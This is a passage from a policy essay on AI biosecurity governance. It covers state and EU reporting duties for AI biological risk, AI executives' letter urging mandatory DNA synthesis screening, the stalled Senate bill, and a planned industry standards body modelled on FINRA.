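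The clearest evidence for the charge would be a company or legislator citing the Forum's work as a reason to reject a bill. Neither Gomez's accusation nor Sanders's demand is based on such a case. Without one, the Forum's influence on legislation is hard to separate from that of its members, which have far more money and, unlike the Forum, no rule against lobbying.

### What the law already requires

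If the companies hoped the Forum would prevent regulation altogether, it has failed. Since 2023 the European Union, California and New York have adopted laws that cover biological risk from advanced AI models. The table summarises the duties most relevant to the Forum's work. The European column follows the code of practice for the EU's AI Act.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
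| Start of duties | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Biological danger | Making it significantly easier for malicious actors to obtain or use weapons, or significantly increasing the harm they could do | Expert-level help with creating or releasing a weapon, contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Closely follows California |
| Who sets the threshold | The company, using measurable levels of risk | The company, in its published framework | The company, in its published framework |
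| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |

The laws draw more on the companies' frameworks than on the Forum's threshold. The EU's phrase about significantly lowering barriers resembles Microsoft's wording and applies to malicious actors of any skill level. California's definition depends on the quality of the model's help and the size of the resulting harm, and does not mention novices. Both governments have also adopted the basic method of the companies' safety frameworks.

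Legislators could require companies to follow their own frameworks because some companies had already shown that this was workable. That counts against the charge that coordination mainly protects reputation and holds off regulation. But companies still choose most of what their frameworks contain, which supports the charge. California's law requires large developers to describe how they take account of "industry-consensus best practices". The Forum's briefs are obvious candidates for these practices, so a vague consensus among six companies could influence what the state accepts as adequate.

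California's definition of catastrophic risk also settles a question that the Forum left open. It excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model, so a company cannot dismiss its model's dangerous answer merely because a competitor's model would give the same one. This largely avoids the shifting baseline that the Forum warned about in May 2025. The legislature adopted the definition about four months after that warning, evidently without having to wait for the companies to agree.

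The reporting duties are less demanding than they look. In California, a biological incident generally becomes reportable only after a catastrophic risk has caused harm, so a company that fixed a dangerous jailbreak before anyone was hurt would probably not have to tell the state. The Forum later recommended roughly the same threshold.

Federal oversight of AI developers has been mostly voluntary. Semafor reported that President Donald Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to submit their frontier models for safety inspections, though companies may decline.

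### The letter on synthetic DNA

On 4 June 2026, some of the same companies' leaders asked Congress for a binding law on a different industry: sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA, and makers of the machines that produce them. In their open letter, reproduced in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), they ask that both be required to check each request for dangerous sequences and verify the customer. Sellers would also have to keep records so that investigators could trace a threat that got past the first check.

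The signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and Meta's chief AI officer. Nobody from Amazon or the Forum's staff is on the published list. The letter makes no requests of AI developers, although it argues that the matter is urgent because AI may remove the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach.

A critic can easily use this to support the charge. The executives warn about a danger that their own products may increase, then ask the government to regulate other companies, so they get credit for supporting regulation and bear almost none of the expense. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* notes approvingly that screening puts little burden on AI development because most of it falls on DNA sellers.

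But the DNA sellers want the law too, so the AI companies were not pushing an unwanted burden onto them. Executives of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies signed the letter, and so did the chair of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium's board. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation, which helped organise the letter, called the proposal "noncontroversial" and said the synthesis industry had itself asked for it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*).

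The letter also calls the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and points out that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. This caution probably helped attract people such as Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI.

Opponents of the proposal object, according to Quartz (2026), that judgements about which sequences are dangerous are subjective and that compliance could be expensive for small firms. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, supports enforceable screening but lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its regulator, among the risks. Large sellers that already screen could favour rules that suit their own software and are hard for new competitors to meet. The sellers' support is therefore good evidence that the law is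 workable, but not that every version of it would be fair.

The sellers' reasoning is more uncomfortable for the AI companies than the letter's failure to mention them. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Ansa's chief executive, Jason Gammack, calls the present arrangement "largely an honor system" and argues that a seller who avoids the cost of screening can win the business. The same argument applies to AI developers, because a permissive rival can take the customers whom strict safeguards turn away.

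An AI executive could answer that the two industries are at different stages. A DNA seller can compare an order with a list of known dangerous sequences, while there is no agreed test for how much a model helps a novice. The difference is real but shrinking. Gammack warns that AI can help people design dangerous sequences that do not resemble anything on the lists, so DNA screening also depends on unfinished science. He still wants the law now, with better technology alongside it. AI companies could likewise accept a legal duty to undergo outside testing, with methods that regulators update as the science improves.

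### Where the bill stands

The main proposal is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 29 January 2026 with Democrat Amy Klobuchar as co-sponsor. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require DNA sellers to screen orders and customers. It would also set up a programme at NIST, the federal standards agency, to test biosecurity tools, and require the government to look for gaps in its oversight, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026).

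Later in June, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) cited the executives' letter in a letter to the White House science office about AI and DNA screening. The executives had asked Congress to act that session, but by 12 November neither the Senate bill nor a House bill on the subject had become law. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* now calls on legislators to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

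The White House acted first, issuing a policy on 5 November that requires anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and DNA-making machines only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen with software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

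The federal screening policy leaves a large gap. A university laboratory with a federal grant will have to use a certified supplier, but a privately funded company can buy from anyone. A supplier that sells only to private customers has no duty to screen under the policy. A future president could also revise the policy without congressional approval.

Even a national law would not reach every seller. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, so an attacker abroad might avoid American rules. Hopkins is more hopeful, because foreign companies might adopt American standards so they can sell in the United States. That would improve screening by exporters but do less about sellers with no American customers.

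The bill's slow progress weakens one part of the case against the Forum, the claim that corporate influence explains the lack of a federal law on AI developers. The DNA screening bill has support from both parties, national security experts, AI executives and the companies it would regulate, yet Congress has not passed it. If a bill with so little opposition can stall, gridlock explains the lack of a law that would face much stronger resistance at least as well as corporate influence does.

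### A standards body without a regulator

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is a better test of what the companies want, because they are designing it themselves. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 called for the United States to create a mostly industry-funded organisation to test the most powerful models before release. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported in September that the three companies had been discussing such a body before Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for coordination on testing and audits.

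According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the companies first wanted federal oversight but now reportedly intend to start on their own. But the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' regulator they are using as a model, gets much of its power from the state.

| | FINRA | The planned authority, as reported | The Forum |
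|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory by law for most brokers who deal with the public | Not settled | Voluntary |
| Government oversight | The securities regulator approves its rules and can overturn its decisions | None planned | None |
| Checks on members | Regular examinations | Might test models itself | None of its own |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion from the industry | Not settled publicly, but more power than the Forum to put standards into effect | None in its public terms |

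A broker whom FINRA expels generally cannot keep dealing with the public, whereas an AI company that left a private standards body could keep selling its models. The new authority might still be much stronger than the Forum if members signed contracts that let it test their models and publish failures. But without a law, it could not compel a company that refused to join, and members could presumably withdraw when a test result threatened an important release.

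Starting without the government may have been the only quick option, since building a federal regulator could take years and the companies might reasonably want shared tests before then. CNA reported that Altman told a conference the industry wanted to coordinate and "make sure we have enough time to do this safely". But starting privately also supports the charge that the companies want to hold off regulation, because they could argue that a working private body makes a public one redundant. Whether they keep asking for federal oversight after the launch will be better evidence of their motives than anything they say before it.

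Gomez's worry about competition applies more to the authority than to the Forum. If the authority required an independent biological assessment costing $5 million before each major release, one assessment would cost 0.025 percent of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and 5 percent for a company with $100 million. Even if membership were voluntary, the smaller company would have to pay or lose sales if large customers insisted on the authority's approval. The authority could reduce the problem by charging according to revenue and by testing only models with dangerous capabilities, whatever the company's size, since a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's.

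Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies most of the chips for advanced AI, called the recent warnings about AI "irresponsible" and suggested they were part of a coordinated campaign. Nvidia earns more when developers build faster, so he is no more impartial than they are.

For biology, the authority's value would depend on powers that the Forum has never claimed. It would need to set a common baseline and have people who do not sell the model decide how much help to a novice is too much. The companies could write such rules without waiting for Congress, but they had not announced any by late September 2026.
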